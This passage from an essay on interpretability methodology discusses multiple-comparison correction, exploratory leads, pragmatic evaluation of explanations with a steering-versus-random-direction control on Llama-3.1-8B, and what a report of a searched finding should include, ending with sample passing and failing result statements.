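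She can also divide the permitted error unevenly. The Bonferroni guarantee holds as long as the thresholds for all the candidates add up to 0.05. If she cares most about sentiment, she might assign 0.04 to its 400 candidates and 0.01 to the other 1,600. Each sentiment candidate then has a threshold of 0.0001, which 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ passes easily. The others have a threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁶, so the extra power on sentiment leaves her with less power elsewhere. She also has to choose this allocation before seeing the results.

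### Whether strict correction stifles exploration

A researcher might object that all this is too strict for a young field, where early work is supposed to produce ideas and following a false lead for an afternoon may do less harm than abandoning a real one. The power figures give this objection some weight, because a search that finds a true correlation of 0.20 only 8% of the time will discard most real effects of that size.

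*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees and exempts work that aims to generate hypotheses. Suppose a researcher searches 2,000 candidates and looks at every one with an uncorrected p-value below 0.001. Chance alone will produce about two of these on average, even if the candidates are correlated. If she finds ten, they are worth following up, and she can publish them as leads, along with the expected number of false ones. She needs a corrected test, or new data, to claim that a particular lead is real.

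*Phantom Evidence* (2026), which examines how generative AI produces false positives in science, warns that an author who reports how many analyses she ran may fare worse in review than a competitor who doesn't. It argues that journals have to solve this by not treating disclosure as a weakness. Until they do, researchers will have a reason to present exploratory findings as planned ones.

### Judging an explanation by its usefulness

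Another objection is that nulls are unnecessary if an explanation works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a pragmatic approach to interpretability, in which researchers choose measurable tasks on today's models that should help make future models safe. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes judging interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field, while leaving room for exploratory research. On this view, if adding a direction to the activations reliably prevents harmful answers, it hardly matters whether the direction really represents harm. It also matters less that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, as long as each one predicts and controls behaviour.

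*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this pragmatic outlook but argues that a usefulness score can still mislead without a null or a measure of uncertainty. A test by Reblitz-Richardson supports this. Earlier work had found that steering Llama-3.1-8B along a harmfulness direction switched 23% of its replies between complying and refusing, which suggested that the direction controlled the behaviour. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the steering on 100 items and added 20 random directions of the same length. The harmfulness direction switched no replies. For the random directions, the 95th percentile of the share of replies switched was 61% at the smaller of two steering strengths and 83% at the larger.

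The harmfulness direction did affect the model, consistently pushing its preference towards the safe reply. The random directions weakened the model's preference until many replies switched. A researcher who judged directions by the number of switched replies would therefore have preferred the random ones, because disrupting the model's preference also raises that number.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accepts that an explanation can be valuable without being provably true, but warns that undisciplined pragmatism can excuse vague claims and success on easy substitutes for the real goal. The pragmatic view changes which controls a researcher needs. If she claims only that an edit reduces harmful answers, a comparison with an untrained network is irrelevant, but she needs new prompts, random edits of the same size and a simple alternative such as a changed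 instruction, all with the same amount of tuning. If she also claims that the edit works *because* the direction represents harm, she needs controls for that too.

### Reporting the result

A report of a searched finding should include:

- the exact claim, and the models and inputs it covers
- every option in the search, including those dropped, and the rule for choosing the winner
- what the control randomises, what it keeps, and which choices the null repeats
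- the winning score, the 95th percentile of the null, the number of randomisations and the corrected p-value
- the false positive rate on data without the structure, with its exact interval
- the effect size the procedure finds 80% of the time, and how the positive control scored against the null
- how many candidates passed, failed and were untestable
- any changes made after the first result

For the second item, *Phantom Evidence* calls for a record that others can check and advises readers to treat any reported number of analyses as a minimum.

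For the invented search, a result that passes might read:

> "We searched 2,000 candidates, and the strongest correlation with sentiment was 0.34, for one component at layer 16. We then repeated the search 999 times on shuffled labels, and only one repetition found a correlation at least as strong (p = 0.002). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation in this model, but we have not tested whether the correlation comes from the input words."

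And one that fails:

> "The best of 2,000 candidates had a correlation of 0.25. Of 999 repetitions on shuffled labels, 499 matched or beat it (p = 0.50). The search detects a planted correlation of 0.35 about 80% of the time but one of 0.20 only about 8% of the time, so a strong correlation is unlikely among these candidates, but a weak one is still possible."
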